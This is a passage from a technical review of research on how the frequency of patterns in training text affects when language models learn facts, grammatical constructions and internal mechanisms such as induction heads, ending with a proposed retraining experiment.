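| Goal | 4,148 | 1,000 |
| Instrument | 1,991 | 128 |
| Beneficiary | 1,523 | 50,000 |
| Source | 1,057 | 5,000 |
| Path | 598 | 1,000 |
| Topic | 518 | 5,000 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.41. The frequency hypothesis predicts a negative correlation, but with only eight roles, one of this size could easily arise by chance. The earliest dates are also suspect, because a model at step 128 has barely begun to learn the frequencies of single words. A stable set of components at that point is unlikely to be a mechanism for semantic roles. By another of the study's measures, the circuit for goals was already indispensable at step 0, before any training.

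The counts are imperfect too, because "at the" can introduce either a place or a time. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity explains why the finished circuit for time uses seven attention heads and the one for location only four. It might also explain why the time circuit settled much later even though the two constructions are almost equally common, but then it should have delayed the location circuit as well.

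## Facts: how often two names occur together, and when the link forms

Facts are easier to count than phrases that introduce semantic roles. The fact that Paris is the capital of France links two names, and a researcher can search the training text for passages that contain both. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for about 10,000 names. They found that a model encodes a type of fact in an especially simple way once the relevant pairs of names have appeared together often enough in its training text, whether that happens early or late in training.

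### One map for a whole relation

A fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital city) and an object (Paris). To complete "The capital of France is", a transformer passes information about France through many layers, and most of the steps are nonlinear. For some relations, though, a single linear map gives nearly the same answer as all those layers:

$$F(s, c) \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the residual stream at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, $c$ is the rest of the prompt, and $F(s, c)$ is the vector after the last layer, which the model turns into "Paris". $W$ and $b$ belong to the relation, so they must also take Japan to Tokyo. Merullo and colleagues estimated them by averaging over eight examples:

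$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right] \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s, c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\,s\right]$$

The derivative describes how the output vector moves when the subject's vector changes slightly.

A map could imitate the model's answers without capturing how the model reaches them, so the main test is causal. Suppose the output vector is $o$ for Paris and $o'$ for Rome. If the map is right, this change to the subject's vector should turn one answer into the other:

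$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o' - o)$$

$W^{+}$ is a pseudoinverse, which undoes $W$ as far as possible. For a two-dimensional example, let $W$ turn $(x, y)$ into $(2x, x + y)$ and let $b = (1, 0)$. If the vector for France is $(1, 2)$, the map turns it into $(3, 3)$, the output for Paris. If the output for Rome is $(5, 3)$, the formula gives $\Delta s = (1, -1)$, and the edited vector $(2, 1)$ produces $(5, 3)$. In a real model, the researcher adds $\Delta s$ to the vector for France and runs the model's later layers. The map's "causality" is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended.

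A second measure, faithfulness, is how often the map predicts the same token as the model. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because an early checkpoint may predict the same token for almost every subject, which makes high faithfulness easy to achieve.

### Counting up to each checkpoint

The study covers 24 relations, such as a country's largest city, a company's chief executive and a star's constellation. Merullo and colleagues fitted maps at eight checkpoints of OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. They also fitted maps in the fully trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

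OLMo's developers released the tools to rebuild its training batches, so the researchers could count how often each pair of names had appeared in the training data by each checkpoint. They counted one co-occurrence for every training sequence that contained both names. They couldn't rebuild GPT-J's batches, so they counted pairs in its whole training text, the Pile.

The average number of co-occurrences in a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlations for subjects and objects counted separately were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Each model also had a threshold above which causality averaged more than 0.9:

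| Model | Exposures counted | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Up to each checkpoint | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Whole training text | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Up to each checkpoint | About 4,000 |

Relations above the threshold had high causality at every stage of training, including the first checkpoint, taken after 2 per cent of the 2 trillion training tokens. OLMo-7B needed a quarter as many exposures as OLMo-1B. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that the circuits they studied formed after similar amounts of text in models of very different sizes. But three models are too few to establish that size has an effect.

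Counting how often two names occur together up to each checkpoint allows a stronger test than a single count for the whole corpus, which can show that common relations have better maps than rare ones but gives each relation the same value throughout training. Suppose one pair occurs 49,000 times in 2 trillion tokens and another occurs 1,000 times, both evenly spread. The first pair reaches its thousandth occurrence at about 41 billion tokens and the second only at 2 trillion. The two links should be about equally strong at those points if exposures matter most, but the second should be stronger if general training matters more. The OLMo results favour exposures, since 41 billion tokens of training were enough for relations that had passed the threshold.

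This advantage comes mostly from comparing relations across checkpoints and less from the exact counts, because in well-mixed text a pair's count at any checkpoint is roughly its total count multiplied by the fraction of training completed. But counts can only rise during training, and most abilities improve, so the two would correlate to some extent across checkpoints even if they were unrelated. Merullo and colleagues don't specify whether the 0.82 figure combines checkpoints. Calculating a separate correlation for each checkpoint would avoid this problem.

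If every relation needs the same number of exposures, learning time is proportional to $1/p$. Under the $1/\sqrt{p}$ rule, common pairs need more exposures than rare ones. A pair 49 times as common is learned in a seventh of the time, after seven times as many exposures. The thresholds can't distinguish these rules, because some relations below them also had good maps. They show how many exposures are enough, and rare relations may need fewer. The count at which each relation first reached a causality of 0.9 would be more informative, although it would be imprecise with only eight checkpoints.

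### What else could explain the correlation

Causality is closely tied to whether the model can do the task, and its correlation with accuracy in OLMo-7B was 0.74 when the prompt included five worked examples. Frequency might therefore improve recall in general, with the linear map as one sign of it. But causality and accuracy sometimes differ. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars. Causality for that relation was only 44 per cent. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was 65 per cent at one checkpoint while accuracy was only 42 per cent. So the model may not learn the facts at the same time as the linear map forms.

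The method may also miss some maps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and fitted the map differently, and reports linear encoding of answers where the earlier method had found little. But a trained probe can pick up information the model doesn't use, so this doesn't show that the model relies on such maps for recall.

The type of relation is a more serious confounder. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) studied 28 relations in the newer OLMo 3 7B. The quality of the map correlated less with co-occurrence (0.46) than with the object's frequency alone (0.57). They measured faithfulness and counted documents in the whole corpus, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

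A better predictor of faithfulness was how highly the answer ranks when the model is given only the subject. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into a neutral prompt such as "France is known for", estimated which words its representation favours, and checked the answer's rank among them. This score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, and they interpret it as a measure of salience. But salience may be part of how frequency has its effect rather than a separate cause, since text that often mentions Paris alongside France would make Paris salient.

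The number of possible answers is a clearer alternative explanation. Maps for a person's mother or father, or for a company's chief executive, matched the model's answer at most 7 per cent of the time, and in these relations almost every subject has a different answer. The map from landmarks to continents, where each continent is the answer for about 189 landmarks, reached 92 per cent.

Comparing subjects within one relation avoids these differences. Rohweder and colleagues tested the capital-city map on 22 countries whose capitals the model knows. The map gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries from the standard dataset, but for only 5 of the other 13, which appear less often in text. The gap is in the direction the frequency hypothesis predicts, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8 per cent of the time.

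Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions, because retraining models on altered text would be too expensive. Instead, they tried to predict how often names occurred in the training text from measurements of the maps. For objects in relations left out of the fitting, the prediction was within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time. For pairs of names, it was barely better than always guessing the average. This counts somewhat against the idea that pair frequency shapes the maps, although the pair counts were tightly clustered, so the average was already a good guess.

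### Learning and forgetting single facts

Counting how often two names occur together is also only a rough way to count facts. The count for France and Paris is the same whether the fact is that Paris is the capital or that it is the largest city. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, show that searching for names causes further errors. "Buffalo" may mean a city, an animal or a football team, and the team may appear as "the Bills". When they searched for every alias and ignored capitalization, only 27 per cent of the passages they checked referred to the right entity, compared with 84 per cent when they searched for full names with the right capitals.

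They instead annotated mentions throughout Wikipedia, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", and trained models on the text. They tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and sorted facts by how often the subject and object had appeared together since the last test. The model learned more of the frequent facts but also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2 per cent of the facts with over 1,000 co-occurrences, and it learned 8 per cent of those with only 1 to 10.

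Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone doesn't determine learning and forgetting. The forgetting is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the model knew more of the frequent facts to begin with and so had more of them to forget. The timing of learning is better evidence, since learning peaked between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries but between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion. Wording may matter too, because among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out.

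Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, used the weaker design, with one whole-corpus count for each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In OLMo-7B, the correlation between frequency and the probability of recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 but reached 0.95 by step 30,000. We can't tell from total counts alone whether frequency mattered less early on or whether too few of the facts had appeared often enough in training by then.

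Frequency is also less useful for predicting individual facts than the high correlation suggests. For English, the best frequency cut-off correctly predicted whether the model would recall a fact in 82 per cent of cases. But the model recalled about 80 per cent of English facts, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. In other languages, the model recalled some facts that were rare in that language because they appeared often in English, which is a form of the indirect evidence described earlier. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) makes a similar point about a single language, where other facts in the text may let a model work out or guess an answer.

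Exposures can be counted much more accurately when the facts are invented. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned such facts rapidly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer in natural text, and that recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100 exposures. These figures are lower than most of the thresholds for linear maps, perhaps because many co-occurrences of real names don't state the fact. A map also has to work across a whole relation, which is harder than recalling one fact.

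### The components that recall facts

These studies use linear maps or correct answers to determine when a model learns a fact. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied the components that contribute to the answers, using 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and 160 facts in ten relations. They traced each predicted token back through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. This takes less compute than activation patching, but it estimates contributions without intervening on the model.

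Components that contributed to all tokens in the sentences counted as general. Others contributed mainly to names, to the answers within one relation, or to the answer for a single fact. Between the first checkpoint and the end of training, the number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024:

| Role of attention head | First checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
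| Specific to a relation's answers | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one fact's answer | 11 | 99 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general heads and later develops specialised ones. The heads specific to one fact changed most. The sets of these heads in the finished model and even the last checkpoint before it had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.2. As with agreement, the heads can keep changing after the model has learned the task.

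The MLP blocks looked more stable, and most stayed general, though many shifted towards the answers of particular relations around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80 per cent. The comparison with heads is uneven because the model has only 32 MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons, and the researchers used a threshold of 0.9 for blocks but 0.1 for heads. They acknowledge that studying whole blocks and using the higher threshold could both make the blocks look more general than they are. The neurons inside a block could also change completely while the block kept its role, as the agreement neurons did in one Pythia run.

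Relations with places as answers reached 80 per cent accuracy at step 25,000, whereas those with people's names took until step 70,000. (The first group also includes athletes' sports and countries' official languages.) Hakimi and colleagues attribute this to task complexity, suggesting that the text contains more prominent people than prominent places, which makes it harder to rank the right person first. The correct name was often among the model's top ten guesses before it was the top one, which fits this explanation.

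However, they didn't control for frequency. Their appendix shows that names in the location group occur about 92,154 times each on average, and those in the person group about 2,001 times. Even the rarest location relation averages 31,585 occurrences per name, while the most common person relation averages 4,317. Official languages had the highest average and were the first relation to reach 100 per cent accuracy, as the frequency hypothesis predicts. Difficulty and frequency would both lead the model to learn the location group first, so the experiment can't distinguish their effects.

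The delay is smaller than the simple frequency rule $1/\sqrt{p}$ predicts. A 46-fold difference in frequency should give a 6.8-fold difference in time, but the difference was 2.8-fold. These frequencies are for single names, though, and the frequencies of pairs may differ less. The comparison also includes only facts that the finished model recalls well, which may hide part of the delay, because the facts it never learned are probably rare ones. It would be fairer to compare location and person facts whose names occur together equally often.

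### How far this carries over to grammar

The thresholds for facts don't apply to constructions, which a model can learn from sentences with different words. At the treebank rates used earlier, Pythia's training data would have included 4,000 embedded questions by the third step and 4,000 pseudo-clefts by about step 105. But the filler-gap mechanism approached its final strength for embedded questions only after about 7.6 million examples. For pseudo-clefts, it was still below its final strength after about 380,000.

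Linear maps are an intermediate case, because a whole relation shares one map while the link between France and Paris is specific to France. Rohweder and colleagues separated these parts by combining $b$ from the capital-city map with $W$ from the largest-city map. The combination got 12 of 22 capitals right, as many as the original map. So $b$ seems to specify the relation, while the subject's vector supplies much of the answer. In the reverse swap, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8.

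If this division is right, the frequency of a pair should mainly affect the subject's part, and the frequency of the whole relation should affect the shared part. Merullo and colleagues' average per pair can't separate these two effects, but adding the total number of co-occurrences in each relation as a second predictor would help.

Word forms would be a closer comparison with grammar. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear maps also approximate morphological relations well. A model can use evidence from thousands of other verbs to learn a regular past tense such as "walked", but it has to learn "went" largely from examples of that word. The pairs "walk"/"walked" and "go"/"went" are both easy to count at each OLMo checkpoint. If grammar differs from facts because evidence is pooled across words, a pair's own frequency should predict when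 the model learns "went" much better than it predicts when the model learns "walked".

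## Experiments that change the frequency in the training text

Frequency and difficulty are correlated in ordinary text, so to isolate the effect of frequency, researchers have to retrain a model on text in which a pattern occurs more or less often and little else changes. Adding checkpoints from the same run doesn't help, because they all come from training on the same text. Researchers have retrained models this way for single verbs, whole constructions and repeated word pairs, but only the work on repeated pairs has measured when a mechanism forms.

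### Verb forms in BERT

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) changed how often a model saw particular verb forms, then tested it on subject-verb agreement. They used BERT, an older transformer that predicts a masked word from the text on both sides, and trained it from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They masked the verb in each test sentence and counted an error if BERT scored the wrong form (such as "add" for "adds") above the right one.

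With unaltered training text, BERT made errors on 3.2 per cent of natural sentences. It did worse on nonsense sentences such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", where the subject is the only clue to the verb's number, with 16.8 per cent errors. Wei and colleagues then separated subjects and verbs that had occurred together in the training text from those that hadn't:

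| | Pair seen in training | Pair never seen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, natural sentences | 3.3% errors | 8.8% errors |
| BERT, nonsense sentences | 15.6% | 17.6% |
| Memory for pairs only, nonsense sentences | 41.2% | 50.0% |

The last row shows a simple rule that picks whichever form occurred more often with that subject, so it can only choose at random for new pairs. BERT did far better, which suggests it had learned something general about singular and plural.

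Word frequency still had a large effect on errors. On nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2 per cent when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5 per cent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. But a common form is usually also common relative to its alternative, so this correlation can't show whether absolute or relative frequency matters. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and put back controlled numbers of those sentences.

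In one experiment, the researchers trained nine models in which each verb form occurred between 1 and 10,000 times. The singular was always as common as the plural. Errors fell steadily as the count rose. In another experiment, they held one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied its competitor's count from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the first form rose as its competitor became more common. Adding the sentences back changed the size of the training text by less than 1 per cent, so a form's own frequency and its competitor's frequency both had a causal effect on errors.

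Wei and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict grammatical number from BERT's activations. The accuracy for the subject's number didn't depend on the verb's frequency, but the accuracy for the verb's own number was much lower for rare forms. Together, the two classifiers' errors came close to BERT's total. The researchers conclude that BERT learns the agreement rule but often misclassifies rare verb forms as singular or plural, and that it needs 10 to 100 examples of a verb to classify it. BERT saw the verb many more times than that, because it trained for 4 million updates and must have gone over the same text repeatedly.

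This explanation doesn't account for the effect of the competing form. The classifier identified the verb's number equally well however common the competing form was, yet BERT predicted that form more often when it was more common. The experiment doesn't show whether a strong preference for the common form overrides the rule or BERT doesn't have the rule in these cases.

The result makes it more plausible that word frequency causes Pythia's early preference for singular verbs. It is weaker evidence about when mechanisms form, because Wei and colleagues tested only finished models. They also changed the frequency of particular verbs, while agreement itself stayed about equally common. The experiment therefore shows how a verb's frequency affects what the model learns about that verb when it has plenty of other text from which to learn agreement in general.

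### Removing a construction's own examples

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model can learn a construction without seeing any examples of it. The construction appears in phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, in about 0.02 per cent of its utterances. They removed these, repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size, and trained transformers with three random seeds.

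A model passed a test item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four corrupted versions, including "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would score 6.25 per cent. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 per cent, and those trained without the examples scored 47 per cent, so removing the examples left nearly two-thirds of the improvement over chance. Misra and Mahowald's search may have missed some examples, but a control in which they deliberately left 300 examples of a scrambled version in the text suggests that missing a few would make little difference.

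Much of the remaining knowledge seems to come from related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases such as "a few days", or sentences such as "six months is a long time", the models assigned the construction a clearly lower probability. Removing a much larger amount of random text lowered it less. Removing phrases with "the" in place of "a", such as "the beautiful five days", had almost no effect, even though they look more like the construction. Removing the related phrases also had a much smaller effect when the training text still contained examples of the construction itself.

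How well a model learns a construction can also depend on how varied the examples are. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into a half with a wide variety of words and a half with a narrow range. The models generally learned the construction better from the varied half, though varying only the numerals made little difference. A study that changes a construction's frequency by repeating the same few sentences could therefore underestimate the effect of frequency.

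Models can learn other constructions from indirect evidence too. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach, known as filtered-corpus training, to a wide range of constructions from BLiMP. Both LSTMs and transformers lost relatively little accuracy. The transformers predicted text better overall, but generalised no better than the LSTMs from indirect evidence.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that provide this evidence, building on the filtered-corpus study by Patil and colleagues. They used influence functions, which estimate how a behaviour $f$ would change if sentence $i$ were missing from a training set of $N$ sentences:

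$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on that sentence, $q$ is the gradient of the behaviour and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A sentence has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also changes the behaviour. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues used a filter to set aside direct examples, then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order.

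Removing the sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon and all five sets of starting parameters. The average extra loss for each phenomenon ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so these sentences aren't just generally useful text.

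Removing the indirect sentences also did more damage than removing 60,000 direct examples, in the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare. The comparison overstates the importance of indirect evidence, because Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. For plurals, determiners and passives, the indirect evidence also includes sentences with the tested construction, because the filters catch only sentences that use the words in the test.

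### Adding examples of one construction

If several constructions share a mechanism, then adding examples of one to the training text should help a model learn the others. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) tried this with the kind of LSTM that Ozaki and colleagues had tested. They added 864 sentences to the model's Wikipedia training text, half of them clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today") and half similar sentences without a gap ("It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today"). They trained another model with 864 sentences for topicalization instead.

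Their measure resembles the licensing score, but here a negative number means that the model has learned the dependency.

| Tested on | Original text | Clefts added | Topicalization added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Clefts | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| Tough-movement | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalization, with an introductory phrase | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

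Adding clefts didn't teach the model topicalization, and even adding topicalization didn't reliably do so, since the result (−0.12) is not statistically significant. Howitt and colleagues conclude that these models learn each construction separately and don't develop a shared representation.

The experiment is a weak test of sharing, however, because the added clefts hardly changed the result for clefts themselves. Only 432 of the new sentences had a gap, in a corpus of about 3 million. If clefts are as common in this corpus as in the web treebank discussed earlier, it already had about 3,700, so the addition raised their frequency by about 12 per cent. We wouldn't expect such a small increase to visibly affect other constructions. The experiment also used LSTMs, whereas the evidence for shared attention heads comes from transformers.

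The removal experiments fit the earlier account of indirect evidence, in which related constructions also contribute to learning, weighted by how much they help. For example, Misra and Mahowald counted 62,744 cases in which a measure such as "six months" behaves like a singular noun. If each provides 5 per cent as much signal as a direct example, together they are equivalent to about 3,137 direct examples, more than the actual 2,448. Doubling the direct examples would then raise the total signal by only 44 per cent and, under the $1/p$ rule, shorten learning by about 30 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

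The 5 per cent is an assumption. None of these studies measured when during training the models learned. A model trained without direct examples might reach about the same accuracy as one trained with them, but much later in training. Testing Misra and Mahowald's models at successive checkpoints would show whether this happens.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Induction heads are easier to date because they form abruptly and have a standard test. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) gave each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, it measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current token the first time. It then fitted three straight lines to the curve of this measure over training, for the initial flat stretch, the steep rise and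 the plateau, and dated the heads to the start of the rise.

They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths, saving 30 checkpoints over 1 billion tokens. With larger models and six Pythia models included, 35 models gave this rule for the number of steps before induction heads emerge:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

$B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the rule gives about 400 steps. That fits Xu's results for Pythia 1B, where most of the change probably happened between steps 512 and 1,000.

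Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. The correlation is high partly because both numbers include the batch size multiplied by the context length. A fairer test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fitting. The rule still did very well on this test, explaining between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation.

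The rule also helps to answer a question raised by the indirect-object circuits, whether learning depends on the number of tokens or the number of steps. Neither number alone is enough to predict when induction heads form, because halving the batch size makes them form after 29 per cent more steps but 35 per cent less text.

Aoyama and colleagues tested frequency directly by selecting 64-token pieces of natural text so that more or fewer of them contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition made the heads' scores rise faster and reach a higher level. It had no significant effect on when the rise began, although the correlation was in the direction that the frequency hypothesis predicts (−0.64, p = 0.12). Judging by those figures, the experiment used about seven models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

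The rule itself also provides weak evidence that frequency has an effect. Doubling either the batch size or the context length doubles the number of tokens per step, but doubling the batch size makes the heads form 23 per cent earlier, while doubling the context length makes them form 35 per cent earlier. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, which could explain the difference.

As with agreement, the result depends on how a study dates the mechanism. Suppose that two heads begin to form at step 1,000, but one improves twice as fast because repetition is more frequent in its training text. If the faster head reaches a given score at step 1,500, the other reaches it at step 2,000. Lower frequency doesn't change when the head begins to form, but it delays the point at which the head is strong enough to be useful. Studies that date a mechanism by its strength, as most of the filler-gap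 work does, would report a delay.

In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues separated the frequency of repetition from its reliability. They generated text from the statistics of English word pairs and varied how often a token had occurred earlier in the text and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. Across 60 models, the final scores of induction heads were more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. The heads formed when 10 per cent of tokens were repeats and 90 per cent of those had the same continuation, but not when 90 per cent were repeats and only 10 per cent of those had the same continuation. In both cases, 9 per cent of tokens completed a repeated pair, so the number of useful examples was the same. This is some of the best evidence for cue reliability as a rival explanation to frequency, though it concerns whether the heads form, not when.

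Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed when induction heads form by altering the training data. They used influence functions to find the training samples that most affected these heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models through the period in which the heads develop. Ignoring up to 10 per cent of samples, chosen for high influence, delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating such samples made them form sooner. The same changes to random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML.

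This shows that the training text can affect when a mechanism forms, but it isn't a clean test of frequency. Chen and colleagues chose samples for their influence on the heads, not because they contained a pattern defined beforehand, and the samples may have been influential because their repetition was unusually reliable. The heads also reached similar final scores whether the samples were removed or duplicated, and they still improved noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of all samples. Ordinary text therefore seems to be enough for induction heads to form eventually, and the influential samples mostly change how quickly the heads form.

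### An experiment on two constructions

No published study appears to both change how often a grammatical construction occurs in the training text and follow its circuit from checkpoint to checkpoint, although a search could have missed one. Kumon and Yanaka followed the mechanism without changing the text. Dahiya and Blondin changed the frequency of indirect-object sentences but measured only accuracy in those models.

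The two constructions in the Pythia comparison would be a good choice, because much the same words can fill both:

- **Embedded question:** The man knows who the teacher liked.
- **Pseudo-cleft:** Who the teacher liked is the man.

Researchers could remove the natural examples of both constructions and make three versions of the training text, each with the same total number of new examples. Embedded questions would be 15 times as common as the other construction in one version, equally common in another and one-fifteenth as common in the third. The new sentences should occupy the same positions in all three versions, so that the rest of the text stays in the same batches. The fillers and verbs should be equally varied, and related constructions such as relative clauses should keep their original frequencies. The researchers would also have to check how reliably each opening predicts a gap,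 because adding sentences can change this too.

For each random seed, the three models should begin with the same parameters. Ten seeds would require 30 training runs, but fewer seeds might not be enough, given how much the agreement circuits in PolyPythias differed. Saving checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 5,000, and less often afterwards, would avoid the gaps between Pythia's checkpoints. A constant learning rate after the warm-up would make early and late steps easier to compare.

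The test sentences must also be the same for all the models. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) trains GPT-2 Small on several altered versions of a corpus, with three seeds each, and keeps the test sentences the same by dropping a test pair from every version if it is unusable in one. For the filler-gap experiment, researchers should measure accuracy, the effect of swapping the whole sentence, and each component's share of that effect. They should also repeat the search for components at each checkpoint, and decide how to date the mechanism before looking at the results.

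Suppose that the time to learn construction $c$ is

$$T_c = \kappa_c\, p_c^{-a}$$

where $p_c$ is its frequency, $\kappa_c$ is its difficulty and $a$ is the strength of the frequency effect. Let $R_1$ be the time for pseudo-clefts divided by the time for embedded questions when embedded questions are 15 times as common, and let $R_2$ be the same ratio when they are 15 times rarer. Then

$$a = \frac{\log(R_1/R_2)}{2\log 15} \qquad \frac{\kappa_{\text{pseudo-cleft}}}{\kappa_{\text{question}}} = \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

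For example, if pseudo-clefts take 5 times as long in the first case and half as long in the second, $a$ is about 0.43 and pseudo-clefts are about 1.6 times as hard to learn. They should then take 1.6 times as long when the frequencies are equal, which would test the formula. If difficulty alone sets the order, the ratio of learning times will be the same in all three versions. If frequency outweighs difficulty, the order will reverse.

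The same models could test whether components shared by both constructions form at different times from those specific to one. The total number of examples stays the same, so attention heads that serve both constructions equally should form at about the same time in all three versions. The neurons that predict "is" after a pseudo-cleft should form earlier when pseudo-clefts are more common. In a fourth version, with twice as many examples of both constructions, the shared heads should form earlier too, unless they form mostly through training on relative clauses and other text.
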